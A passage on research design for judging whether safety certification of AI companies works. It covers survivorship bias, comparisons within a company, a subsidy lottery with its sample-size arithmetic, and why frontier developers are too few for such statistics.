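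Researchers should also track companies that close. Levine and Toffel (2008), in *How the ISO 9001 Standard for Quality Management Systems Affects Employees*, compared nearly 1,000 matched Californian companies and found that certified companies were far less likely to go out of business. If careless AI companies fail more often, a study of only the survivors would compare certified companies with unusually careful uncertified ones.

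When a certificate covers only some of a company's services, researchers could estimate the standard's effect by comparing those services with the others before and after the audit. A new chief executive or a bigger safety budget would affect both groups, so it would be less likely to distort the result. The comparison would understate the benefit if staff also applied what they had learned to the uncertified services.

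A lottery would give stronger evidence than any of these comparisons. A government that wanted to help small companies could offer to pay for certification and draw lots among the applicants. Researchers would then compare all the applicants who received an offer with all those who didn't, whether or not they got certified. If only half of the winners got certified, and none of the losers did, the average difference would be half as large as if every winner had, and the study would need four times as many companies, about 560 in each group. At the prices companies have paid for ISO 14001 certificates, this would be expensive, though perhaps not for a government that was going to subsidise certification anyway.

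None of this would work for frontier developers, because there are too few of them. With six certified companies and six others, certification would have to raise scores by at least 24 points before researchers had a good chance of noticing the effect. Researchers would learn more from dated records of individual releases, which might show that staff delayed a launch or added a safeguard because the standard required it. Developers rarely show such records to outsiders, so a regulator with the legal power to demand them would have the best chance of finding such cases.
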